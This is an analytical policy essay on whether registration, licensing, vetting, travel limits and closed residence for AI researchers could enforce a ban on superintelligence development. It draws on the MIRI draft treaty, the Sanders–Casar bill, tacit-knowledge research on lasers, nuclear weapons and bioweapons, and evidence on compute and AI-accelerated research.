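# Licensing, vetting and movement controls on AI researchers under a development ban

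## What a ban would forbid and how controls on people could enforce it

A development ban is a law or treaty that forbids building AI systems above a stated level of autonomy, generality or capability, while allowing narrower tools. Its usual target is superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. People who favour a ban mostly fear that such a system would pursue goals its makers never intended and that nobody could stop it. Bills with this aim exist in the United States and the United Kingdom (Perrigo, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, 2026), but as of December 2026 no country has a ban in force.

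Personnel controls are rules that a state applies to people because of their knowledge, job or access. Governments have long applied them to weapons scientists and staff who handle sensitive technology. A ban on AI development raises the question of whether to apply them to machine-learning experts too, because inspectors can count chips, but much of the know-how is in people's heads.

### What goes into a frontier model

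A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability reached so far. It consists of hundreds of billions to trillions of numbers, called weights, which an automated training process adjusts until the model performs well. Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps that chips carry out. A developer needs specialised chips, data, algorithms (here meaning the model's design and training methods) and skilled staff. Staff draw on published papers and on tacit knowledge, which is practical skill learned by doing the work or working beside others.

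AI now does part of that staff's job. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that models from the AI company Anthropic were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026).

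Chips are the easiest input for a state to control. NVIDIA designs most AI chips, TSMC manufactures them, and only ASML makes the advanced lithography machines that TSMC uses. Frontier training takes thousands of these expensive chips. Most ban proposals therefore begin with a ceiling on training compute. But a ceiling doesn't directly limit progress in algorithms, and better algorithms get more capability out of the same chips.

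*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the operations (FLOP) needed to reach a given capability fall about threefold each year. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants a halt to superintelligence development. If a model takes C operations to train today, an equally capable one would take C/3^t after t years. GPT-4 was the first model to pass 10^25 FLOP. At the estimated rate, a developer could match the result of a 10^25 FLOP run with 10^24 FLOP after a little over two years, and with 10^22 after a little over six.

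The amount of hardware needed shrinks at the same pace. Scher and colleagues would let owners keep up to 16 H100s (a standard NVIDIA AI chip) outside monitored facilities, but that limit would have to drop to one H100 in about two and a half years to give inspectors the same assurance. An H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, so inspectors would have to monitor those too within five years. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

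The arithmetic assumes a steady rate, but progress could be slower or faster. Researchers achieved the threefold trend while their supply of chips was growing, and they need chips to test new ideas, so a cap on chips might slow progress in algorithms too. Single inventions have also beaten the trend. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, nearly two years' progress in one step. Scher and colleagues worry most about such jumps, which might give an enforcement agency little warning, and about approaches other than deep learning that would need far fewer chips from the outset. They call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea" but conclude that a ban cannot hold without it.

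### What the proposals say about people

The MIRI draft is a treaty that the United States and China would lead and other states would join. It prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement adds a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training, the further training of a finished base model. These limits are low enough that no one could legally train the equal of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, by the same methods, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. People could keep using existing models.

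A separate article restricts research that would advance general AI towards superintelligence or help violators escape detection. Some of this research would be controlled (lawful but monitored), and some would be prohibited outright. Narrow applications such as medical diagnosis would remain unrestricted. An international technical body would keep the list of restricted topics, and each state would create or empower a domestic agency to enforce the restrictions.

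The draft is less detailed on individuals than on chips. Scher and colleagues want verification to rely on intelligence gathering, interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers, using non-invasive methods. The only travel measure in MIRI's summary is a visa ban, a sanction against states or groups that try to build superintelligence. Much would depend on domestic agencies, and those in Beijing and Washington would probably interpret "non-invasive" differently. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could misuse the tracking of researchers for authoritarian ends. They answer that an unchecked race would concentrate far more power among far fewer people, which is a reason to accept some tracking but doesn't settle how much.

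The draft has no end date, and Scher and colleagues expect that a halt might last decades. A covered person, meaning someone subject to controls because of their knowledge, job or access, could spend an entire career under those controls.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes a different line in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. The essay would forbid systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, but allow tools that lack at least one of the three. A self-driving car, for example, acts on its own but only on the road, while a system that answers questions on any subject may be general and intelligent without acting independently. The essay relies mainly on legal liability for developers and limits on computing power. Personnel controls would be difficult to design around a forbidden combination, because an engineer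 who improves a lawful general assistant has most of the skills needed to build the unlawful autonomous one, and may well have the same job title as someone building it.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, relies on criminal law. It would permanently ban superintelligence, defined as a system that either exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), it would also pause work on "advanced" AI, which the bill's official summary defines as 10^25 FLOP or more, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has staff and rules. After that, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department.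 Firms would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

Those duties fall on firms, but the penalties also apply to individuals. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an outline that Sanders and Casar released before the bill, sets a maximum of 20 years in prison for persons and a "corporate death penalty" for entities. They compared the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. According to Reason, the criminal provisions cover reckless as well as intentional violations. Recklessness in criminal law generally means consciously running a serious risk, so a researcher could commit the offence without intending to build anything forbidden.

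How many researchers that would expose depends on a further clause, which bars anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic". The six listed include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, to deceive humans, and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Reason, a libertarian magazine hostile to the bill, points out that the sponsors' own press release describes today's models as automating research. On that reading, the bill would make the current work of every leading American laboratory criminal. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, which is compatible with Reason's point, since most AI products are not frontier models. The objection looks sound on the wording that Reason quotes, and engineers would not know what was banned until a court settled what "automate"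 means.

The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, as Cappelletti reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). In November Casar spoke of a "skinny bill" for the next Congress, aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. Such a ban would regulate a research method, so it would apply even more directly to the daily work of individual people.

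### From registration to closed residence

A criminal penalty applies only after someone has broken the law and an investigator has found out. States that want to act earlier can choose from the controls in the table, which are listed from mildest to harshest.

| Control | What the state requires | What an enforcement agency gains |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Name, employer and field of work, with no permission needed | A list of people able to do restricted research |
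| Licence | Permission for a person, project or site before certain work is lawful | Power to refuse or withdraw permission |
| Vetting | Checks on background, contacts and conduct, before and during access | Some warning of who might leak secrets or join a hidden project |
| Limits on sharing knowledge with foreigners | Approval before a foreign national sees controlled technology, even inside the country | Slower spread of know-how abroad |
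| Travel approval | Permission before a trip abroad | A record of trips and the chance to stop one |
| Exit ban | The person stays in the country, whether by law or because an employer holds the passport | An expert who remains within reach of domestic law |
| Closed residence | Home and work inside a site with controlled entry and movement | Close knowledge of where experts are and whom they meet |

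The order is only approximate, because a refused licence can end a career, while a travel rule may require only a form and a week's wait. Registration, licensing, vetting and limits on sharing apply to work or access, so a person can usually escape them by changing jobs. The later controls (travel approval, exit bans and closed residence) restrict where the person may be. They make sense only if the state regards the knowledge itself as the hazard, since people keep what they know after leaving a laboratory.

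If algorithms improve enough, a firm might be able to train a forbidden model in secret on a cluster of chips too small for inspectors to notice. It would still need a team that knows how to run the training. With a register of AI researchers, an agency could notice that several people with the right skills had left their jobs and stopped publishing. The agency would not learn from the register what they were doing, and it would miss anyone who had learned the skills without registering.

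Under a licensing law, prosecutors need to prove only that an unlicensed person did work that requires a licence. Under a law like the Sanders and Casar bill, they must prove what a system can do, which may take months of expert testing and may be impossible if the defendants have deleted the weights. But a licensing law also covers harmless work, and the agency has to decide in advance which work requires a licence.

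Licensing and vetting don't help much if a research team moves abroad. A state that has not joined the ban could offer them chips, money and legal protection. A government that fears this will be drawn towards travel approval and exit bans, even if it first intended only modest controls.

### Protecting a lead and enforcing a ban

No development ban is in force anywhere, so there is no direct evidence of how personnel controls would enforce one. The available evidence comes from analogies with nuclear, biological and cryptographic work, and from controls that states have adopted for national advantage, such as US and Chinese limits on foreign access to AI technology and on experts' movements. Because those national controls have a different purpose from a ban, they support only limited conclusions about how a ban could be enforced.

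A security control protects one state's lead. In the week that Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, President Donald Trump said of the American lead over China that "we're going to keep it that way", according to Roll Call. Such controls aim to keep foreigners from acquiring knowledge and citizens from selling it. A citizen who stays at home and builds the world's most powerful model extends that lead, but is the first person a ban has to stop.

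The two aims call for different rules. The American "deemed export" rule treats showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country as an export to that person's country. It doesn't cover one American engineer teaching another, which is the ordinary way that frontier skills spread within an American laboratory, so a ban that borrowed the rule unchanged would leave most of the relevant experts unrestricted. Exit bans would suit a development ban better, since they keep experts away from foreign employers whichever aim they serve. But without domestic restrictions, an exit ban only keeps experts in the country, where they can still help the state compete in the AI race.

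Secrecy causes a second mismatch, because a state guarding a lead wants as few outsiders as possible to know who its best people are and what they do. Under the MIRI draft, both American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve each monitored training run on site, and researchers would sit for interviews about their work. A clearance system built to keep foreign officials away from experts would have to let some of those officials meet them. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up the American lead and risk leaking sensitive information.

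Employers also have much less reason to enforce a ban than to enforce security controls. A company usually gains when the state helps it keep trade secrets from a foreign rival, so it has reason to run background checks and write a careful technology control plan, the internal document that sets out who may see what. A ban forbids the company's most ambitious product, though some of its staff may welcome that. Cappelletti reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill. Security controls often rely on employers to do most of the checking, but an agency that enforced a ban this way would be relying on the companies the ban restricts.

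Partial success is also worth less under a ban than when the aim is to stay a year ahead of a rival, which a one-year delay would achieve. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause without China would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a joint American and Chinese halt without global enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years before the next country did. Personnel controls in one or two states would therefore have to spread to every country where experts could usefully work, including countries that have never licensed or vetted computer scientists.

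## Deciding whether restricting experts would slow anyone down

Licensing, vetting and movement controls make sense only if experts are hard to replace. If a competent newcomer could build a frontier model from published papers and downloaded code, a state could license and watch every known expert without slowing anyone down. Anyone designing a ban therefore has to work out how much of the necessary skill only experts have, and how long that will remain true now that AI does part of the research.

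### Skills that do not travel on paper

The chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea that scientists depend on tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words. Most people who can ride a bicycle, for example, could not write instructions that would let a beginner do it. People can put explicit knowledge into words, symbols or computer files, so it can reach anyone able to read them.

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins traced how physicists learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory first ran in 1968 and announced in 1970. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and he interviewed people at all seven and later at five laboratories in North America. The equipment was fairly cheap, and success was easy to recognise because the laser either worked or didn't. Nobody Collins spoke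 to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even when they had unpublished reports. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had the skill, or had taken on someone who had worked there.

Collins explained one cause of failure in Physics Today's *Q&A*. A large capacitor had to sit close to the top electrode, and people who had seen a working laser built a frame to hold it there. People with only a circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the connecting wire too long for the laser to fire. Written instructions could also make the job look harder than it was. One laboratory could not machine its electrodes to the equations it had received, while another filed them roughly to shape and a third used lengths of aluminium banister rail.

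The length of such gaps varies widely. Western laboratories took about 20 years to repeat a Russian measurement of the quality of sapphire crystals, a delay that Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, attributes at least partly to tacit knowledge. British laboratories were building TEA lasers within eighteen months of the announcement, even though rivalry led some scientists to answer visitors' questions but volunteer nothing. Much of the laser skill crossed the Atlantic through visits and telephone calls, which would remain possible if a state only stopped its experts from emigrating.

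### The argument that nuclear weapons could be uninvented

Skill that exists only in people can be lost when they die. In a 1995 essay, which MacKenzie reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (1996), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that this could happen with nuclear weapons. If design and production stopped for perhaps two generations, they wrote, the tacit knowledge might vanish, and a later government would have to reinvent the weapon even if it had the old drawings. They were disagreeing with most defence scholars, who held that nobody could uninvent the bomb because the physics was public.

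Part of MacKenzie and Spinardi's evidence in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* is the history of Los Alamos, the American wartime laboratory. The basic idea of an atomic bomb was in place by early 1943, when the physicist Robert Serber lectured on it to the first recruits. They recount that another physicist, Eugene Wigner, advised Edward Teller not to join because he thought the remaining work would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them to work on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

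MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of American weapons laboratories. Designers used computer programs of up to a million lines, but said that even the best ones left out major pieces of physics. They considered a prediction within 25 per cent of the measured explosive yield pretty good. A new designer needed about five years under senior colleagues to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained. One designer had tried to put the whole craft into a classified textbook and failed.

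The spread of the bomb to other countries gives more mixed support. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet designers, with Stalin's full backing, took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. But they also had to produce plutonium in a country that the war had devastated, so missing skills explain only part of the time. Britain fits the theory less well, because several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb and their copy still took longer than the original. Experienced people evidently weren't enough without the industry to support them. Iraq, by contrast, bought furnaces, presses, high-speed cameras and weapons-related software, but by 1991 it still had no settled practical design, and MacKenzie and Spinardi identify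 a shortage of skilled staff as its main weakness.

MacKenzie and Spinardi qualify their argument that nuclear weapons could be uninvented if designers' tacit knowledge were lost. A government that knows a bomb is possible will persist through early failures, and it can draw on skills from nuclear power and conventional explosives. A group content with a crude weapon might need less skill than any state programme has used. Many of the designers they interviewed also opposed a ban on nuclear testing, which gave them a reason to stress how much their judgement depended on tests.

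Other evidence points against restricting experts. *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, published in Nautilus, describes how the Livermore weapons laboratory asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from unclassified sources in the 1960s. They produced a credible design. They did not have to build the bomb, and much of the tacit skill lies in building, but the result shows how much a capable outsider can work out from public physics.

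The United States has since gone through something like the lapse that MacKenzie and Spinardi imagined. Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing* reports that, according to the head of the American nuclear security agency, the designers still at the laboratories who had taken a weapon from concept to service would fit in one bus. The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* says the laboratories still trained a new generation, using supercomputer simulations and underground experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. It is uncertain how well these people could design an entirely new weapon, but the permitted work clearly preserved some of the skill.

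The same could happen under an AI ban. The MIRI draft would allow monitored training runs below its ceiling, and these would keep engineers in practice. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats the loss of tacit knowledge as only one part of dismantling a weapons complex, alongside its materials, institutions and the meaning people attach to the weapons. An AI ban that relied on forgetting alone would probably need decades and a much wider prohibition than the current drafts contain.

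### Bioweapons programmes that had the recipes

Biological weapons are a useful comparison because much of the underlying science is public and materials are a smaller obstacle than they are for a nuclear bomb. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, disputed the common belief that the knowledge spreads easily. For a later book of the same title, she interviewed former American and Soviet bioweapons scientists and searched archives, and found that programmes were slow and expensive and rarely achieved the expected results, however much a government spent. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a case study of a former Soviet plant in Kazakhstan, similarly found that money, equipment and written recipes could not replace the accumulated experience of the people who had worked there.

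Her explanation is mostly about organisation. A programme succeeds to the extent that its staff can create knowledge and pass it to one another, and many programmes made that difficult. The American programme suffered from poor coordination, repeated reorganisation and low priority, as a scholars' roundtable published by ISSF notes. Secrecy causes particular trouble because a covert programme has to limit who meets whom to avoid notice, but scientists need those meetings to share practical skill. *Barriers to Bioweapons* presents this conflict as a central obstacle for covert programmes.

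This finding supports personnel controls in a way that the nuclear cases do not. A ban with active monitoring would force violators to work in secret, and secrecy would slow them even if they had recruited good people. A hidden laboratory could not openly advertise jobs, consult former colleagues or send staff to conferences. The comparison is limited, though, because living organisms vary from batch to batch in ways that computer code does not, and because the failures came from low priority and bad management as well as missing skills. A determined state could run a secret AI project better than the United States ran its bioweapons programme.

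In a 2024 interview that George Mason University (2024) summarised, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley said that AI did not remove the expertise barrier, because new tools require new expertise to solve the problems they create. That was a reasonable view of the tools available at the time. It is much less certain for AI research itself, where current models do a good deal of the expert work.

### What is tacit in frontier training

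Much of the knowledge behind a frontier model is written down. Researchers describe methods in papers, and the developers of some open-weight models, which anyone can download, have published long accounts of how they trained them. Training code also leaves out less than a circuit diagram, because a program has to specify every step or it won't run. The diagram for the TEA laser, for example, didn't show how long a wire could be. An engineer who leaves with a company's code therefore takes more of its know-how than a laser physicist could have taken in a notebook.

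People can also copy the result without learning the skill. One British laboratory in Collins's study failed to build a laser and bought one instead. Downloading an open-weight model is easier still, because another copy costs almost nothing. A developer can also use distillation, training one model on a stronger model's outputs, to gain many of the stronger model's abilities without learning how its makers produced them. Personnel controls would do little to stop anyone from reaching capabilities already available in these ways.

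More of the skill is tacit when a team tries to go beyond existing models. In a run on thousands of chips, hardware fails and the model's error rate may suddenly jump. Engineers have to decide whether to wait, change the settings or go back to an earlier saved version, and a wrong choice can waste weeks of computing. They also have to judge which ideas deserve a large run. Many ideas that do well in small experiments work badly at scale, according to industry practitioners cited in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a MIRI paper on how inspectors could check compliance.

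Even small-scale results can depend on know-how that papers leave out. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that scaling up transformers with SGD, an older training method, was nearly impossible when training on more than 128 examples at a time. Other researchers had found that, with the right settings, SGD nearly matched the newer method that had replaced it. Someone who knew those settings could have saved Gundlach's team a lot of work, as a visitor to the right laser laboratory could in 1971.

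### How much research fits on a few chips

The value of controlling people also depends on how well a state can control chips. If useful research needs a large data centre, inspectors can find the building and have less reason to follow the researchers.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) covers 36 innovations in pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of text. The innovations came from the published designs of two open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, used the original paper for each innovation to add up the operations in its experiments and note the hardware. About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more than 8 H100s, or with no more operations than GPT-2 took to train. The transformer needed about 4 × 10^19 operations and one machine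 with eight older chips. Nine took almost no computation because they were more efficient ways of doing the same mathematics, although testing some of them required many chips for a short time.

The MIRI draft would let an owner keep up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of even about 8 in the world. Barnett concludes that limits on computing power are unlikely to slow progress in algorithms dramatically unless governments combine them with other measures, such as legal restrictions. On this evidence, a state has a strong reason to consider controls on researchers as well as chips.

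But the figures leave out a lot of computing. Barnett counted only the experiments in the paper that introduced each idea, which excludes failed attempts, later tests on bigger models, and the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI. Requirements also rose over time. Among innovations that needed significant computation, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continued to 2028, the median innovation would use around 1,000 H100s. On the other hand, researchers under a cap would learn to use less computing, and they might turn to ideas that need less of it to test.

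Gundlach and colleagues give a stronger reason to think that a chip limit would slow research. They found that the new methods with the largest gains saved a greater share of the computation needed to reach a given level of performance as the scale increased. Forecasters have often assumed that a method which saves half the computation in a small test also saves half in a large one. Most innovations do behave this way, but their gains are small.

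Gundlach and colleagues trained small transformers and compared them with LSTMs, the older design they replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation to reach an easy performance target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating this trend to the computing budgets of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, implies a gain of roughly 350-fold. A better rule for dividing computation between model size and the amount of data added a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88 per cent of the efficiency gains up to 2023 that the researchers could reconstruct. Developers with small budgets gained far less than the frontier companies did. This dependence on scale may also help explain why estimates of the transformer's gain differ so widely. Scher and colleagues, for example, used a much lower factor of 7.2.

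The 350-fold figure is an extrapolation from models with tens of millions of parameters or fewer, and a slightly different slope would change it substantially. The experiments also provide little evidence about training data or the reasoning methods introduced since 2023. Still, the main finding is compatible with Barnett's. For example, the transformer's inventors needed only eight chips, but most of its value appeared in much larger models, so a researcher with a few chips can invent such a method without being able to tell whether it matters.

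Under a cap on chips, many people could produce ideas but few could test them properly. Someone with good judgement about what scales would be especially valuable, because they could do without some of the missing experiments. But researchers acquire this judgement largely by watching large training runs succeed and fail. If the ban held, their experience would gradually go out of date, as nuclear weapons designers feared theirs would without tests. Personnel controls would probably matter most in the early years, while a violator could still recruit people with recent frontier experience.

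### Whether AI research still needs people

All of this assumes that humans do the research. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI's own contribution, suggests that this is becoming less true. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports a wide range for the estimate, from about 1.3 to 3 times. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

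AI is strongest where a computer can check the answer. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long human testers need for the tasks the model can complete. In METR's original results, the time horizon doubled every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurement with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but judgement lagged behind coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

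The gap may exist because developers have improved coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that a program can check. The method is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in Newsroom America's example of choosing a new research direction. A team with few chips would need that judgement most, so people who have it could stay valuable after AI had taken over most of the coding. But two tasks are weak evidence, and nobody knows how long the gap will last.

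These results suggest that a team still benefits from experienced people but needs fewer of them for each piece of work. The effects of a cap on chips are harder to predict. The researcher Tom Davidson argues in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that the doubling at Anthropic rules out the strongest claims that computing power holds research back, because more AI labour did speed up progress. He still thinks that a shortage of computing power could slow research later, particularly if the value of important algorithms becomes clear only at new scales. Anthropic achieved its speed-up with a frontier company's large supply of chips. A hidden team with 16 H100s would run short much sooner and would have to use some of those chips to run its AI researchers.

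Automation also makes research skill easier to spread. An expert takes years to train a successor, but anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy whatever research skill the model has. Scher points out that AI systems doing research would be harder to detect than human researchers, especially if small models running on home computers could do the work. States would face fewer legal and moral objections to monitoring these systems, though, because a model has no career or family life to disrupt.

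### When controls on people would buy time

Scher's informal guess is that criminalising frontier research would cut the effort devoted to it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, depending on how credible enforcement was. Without that cut, the limit on unmonitored hardware would have to fall from 16 H100s to one over two and a half years. If progress slowed in proportion to effort, cutting effort to 10 per cent would stretch that period to 25 years. If AI then made each remaining researcher ten times as productive, the period would shrink back to two and a half years.

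Losing nine-tenths of researchers would probably reduce progress by less than nine-tenths, because large fields duplicate work. Criminal law and a shortage of investment would cause much of the fall in research effort even without a register or travel rules. Personnel controls would add to that fall mainly by making people expect to be caught if they broke the ban.

The case for restricting experts is strongest if chips are already scarce. A team with plenty of computing power can learn by trial and error, as Soviet bomb designers did, while a team without it depends on people who know which experiments to skip. The controls would also have to cover the kind of informal contact through which the physicists Collins studied learned, since an expert can give useful advice in a telephone call. And they would have to begin before models capable of independent research became widely available.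 Experts in frontier training may be quicker to replace than bomb designers were, because people have been training very large language models for less than a decade and nobody has needed a longer apprenticeship than that.

The effect of controls also depends on who is breaking the ban. An established company has known staff and a business to lose, so controls on its employees could work well. Academics working alone might be few and slow, but they could discover an approach that uses different skills and hardly any chips, and a register of today's experts might not include them. A government running its own secret project would exempt the people it needed. Its controls would then slow private companies but leave the most dangerous project untouched, unless foreign inspectors could interview the government's experts or the project's staff reported it.

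Controls on people would do little to delay someone who only wants to match an existing open-weight model, or who has enough chips for newcomers to learn by running experiments. They would cause even less delay once a widely available model could do frontier research without expert help. A state would then have to control the model's weights and the chips that run it, because a violator would no longer need most of the people on the state's register.

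## Defining which experts are covered

Officials enforcing a personnel control need a test they can apply to a named person. Controlling people with recent experience of frontier training would help a development ban most, but no public record lists them all, and many have the same job titles as engineers who do harmless work. Drafters must therefore first decide which research the ban restricts, and then how to identify the people who can do it.

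### What counts as restricted research

In Article VIII of the MIRI draft treaty, Scher and colleagues list four categories of restricted research:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its capabilities or dramatically cut the computation it needs
- methods for training a model across scattered sites, outside monitored facilities, or for evading the treaty's computing limits
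- advances in manufacturing AI chips or their components
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

A Research Controls division within the treaty's technical body would decide which of this work is controlled and which is prohibited, and would review the controlled research that states monitor. States would also have to prevent any help with prohibited research, such as funding it, supervising it or supplying chips for it. This rule could cover people who do none of the research themselves, such as a professor whose doctoral student chooses a forbidden topic.

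The draft gives no figures for "significantly" or "dramatically". Its commentary is broader than the article and calls for a prohibition on all research that might make AI more capable or cheaper to train. An engineer who cut training costs by 2 per cent would probably be covered by the commentary but not by the article.

The revised Article VIII covers other approaches to AI as well as machine learning from the start, although the treaty's overview still describes those approaches as a possible later addition. The wider wording guards against a method that needs few chips, but it could also cover logicians or neuroscientists who have never trained a large model.

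The drafters acknowledged soon after publication that they did not yet have good answers about the article's details. Scher's later paper on verification also leaves open which research a treaty should restrict. The division would therefore decide much of what is restricted after governments had signed, and could change it later. American officials have similar discretion over nuclear information, which is "born secret" and stays secret unless they release it. This flexibility helps the rules keep up with the science, but a researcher could become a covered person without changing their work.

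### Outcomes and precursors

Some proposals to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that performs at human level across all cognitive tasks, avoid these details by prohibiting any AI that could cause human extinction. Hernandez (2025), in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, argues that such a law would be unworkable because nobody could prove a violation until it was too late. Hernandez would instead ban specific precursors, such as a system's ability to copy itself without help, and hold developers liable whether or not they intended harm.

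TsviBT (2024) asked in *What could a policy banning AGI look like?* whether vague definitions really matter, since courts work with them all the time. Hernandez replies in the essay that society can survive a wrong verdict on whether a killing was murder or manslaughter, but might not survive a mistake about AGI. Vagueness is also a problem for individual researchers, who need to know beforehand which work would lead to prison or a travel restriction. The phrase "work that could lead to extinction" gives them very little guidance.

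The Sanders and Casar bill shows that listing precursors doesn't remove the problem. According to Reason, the bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and gives six examples. It mentions recursive self-improvement once without defining it. In their outline, Sanders and Casar also count a system as superintelligent if someone could easily modify it to match human performance across a broad range of tasks, so an engineer's guilt might depend on what another person could do with the finished model.

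Hernandez uses nuclear control as a model, with its thresholds of 8 kilograms of plutonium and 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, but abilities such as deception come in degrees, and their measurement varies with the test. The comparison is also loose because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses those quantities to plan inspections, and a state that diverts less can still be breaking its obligations.

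Work history is a clearer criterion. A law could cover anyone who did technical work on a training run above 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in the MIRI draft. Employers would have most of the records, and officials would not have to predict what a system might become. The rule would still be crude. Hernandez warns that company lawyers would look for ways around computing limits. A firm might, for example, divide one project into several smaller runs.

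### How many people have the skills

Scher and colleagues give a range of head-counts, from a few hundred people to tens of millions.

| Group | Approximate size | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds | Common belief in the field and one executive's estimate |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | 5,000 | Names credited on six models, with an allowance for other companies |
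| People attending top AI conferences | 70,000 | Estimated attendance |
| Employees of AI hardware companies | 1 million | Total staff of ten companies |
| People with basic technical AI knowledge | Millions or tens of millions | Users of AI software sites and students of an online course |

Scher and colleagues report that in a 2025 interview David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, guessed that he would trust fewer than 150 people ("sub-150") to build a frontier model with a very large computing budget. Such a judgement about reputation is hard to write into a statute. Officials could ask company heads to name such people, but a company that hoped to keep its best staff unrestricted would have a reason to leave them out.

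Scher and colleagues based the figure of 5,000 on the number of people credited on Gemini 1.5 (1,135), Llama 3 (559), GPT-5 (470), DeepSeek-V3 (199), Qwen3 (177) and Kimi K2 (168). They nearly doubled the total of 2,708 because Anthropic, xAI and others had not published enough detail to count. Credits are an uneven measure, since they can include people with minor roles and count people twice if they changed employers. The lists also date from 2024 and 2025, so the number has probably grown.

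The larger figures are even rougher guides to the number of relevant experts. The ten hardware companies employed 896,000 people, but that includes everyone at Samsung and Huawei, which also make phones. Scher and colleagues think the crucial hardware researchers may number only a few thousand. At the bottom of the table, they cite 8 million users of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and about 4.8 million people who took the computer scientist Andrew Ng's machine-learning course. Most of those people could not train a frontier model.

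The choice of group largely determines how many people a state restricts unnecessarily. If 150 people were critical and all of them worked at the top companies, a register of 5,000 would contain about 33 names for each critical person. A register of 70,000 conference attendees would contain about 467, even if every critical person attended. Some of the others would still be worth covering, because a hidden project also needs competent engineers. But the benefit of covering each extra person falls quickly as the group widens.

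### Five ways to recognise an expert

An agency could define covered experts by their current jobs, because employers can supply lists, but the ban would soon make those lists useless. AI companies could keep selling access to existing models, as Scher notes, but would have to stop frontier research, and many researchers would presumably leave. They would then drop off the lists just when the agency most wanted to know where they had gone.

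Past work is a better guide to what someone knows. The MIRI draft partly takes this approach by covering people who previously worked on restricted topics. But the agency would have to collect employment records from before the ban, and it would restrict people for work that was lawful when they did it. This approach would also miss newcomers, who have no work history in the field.

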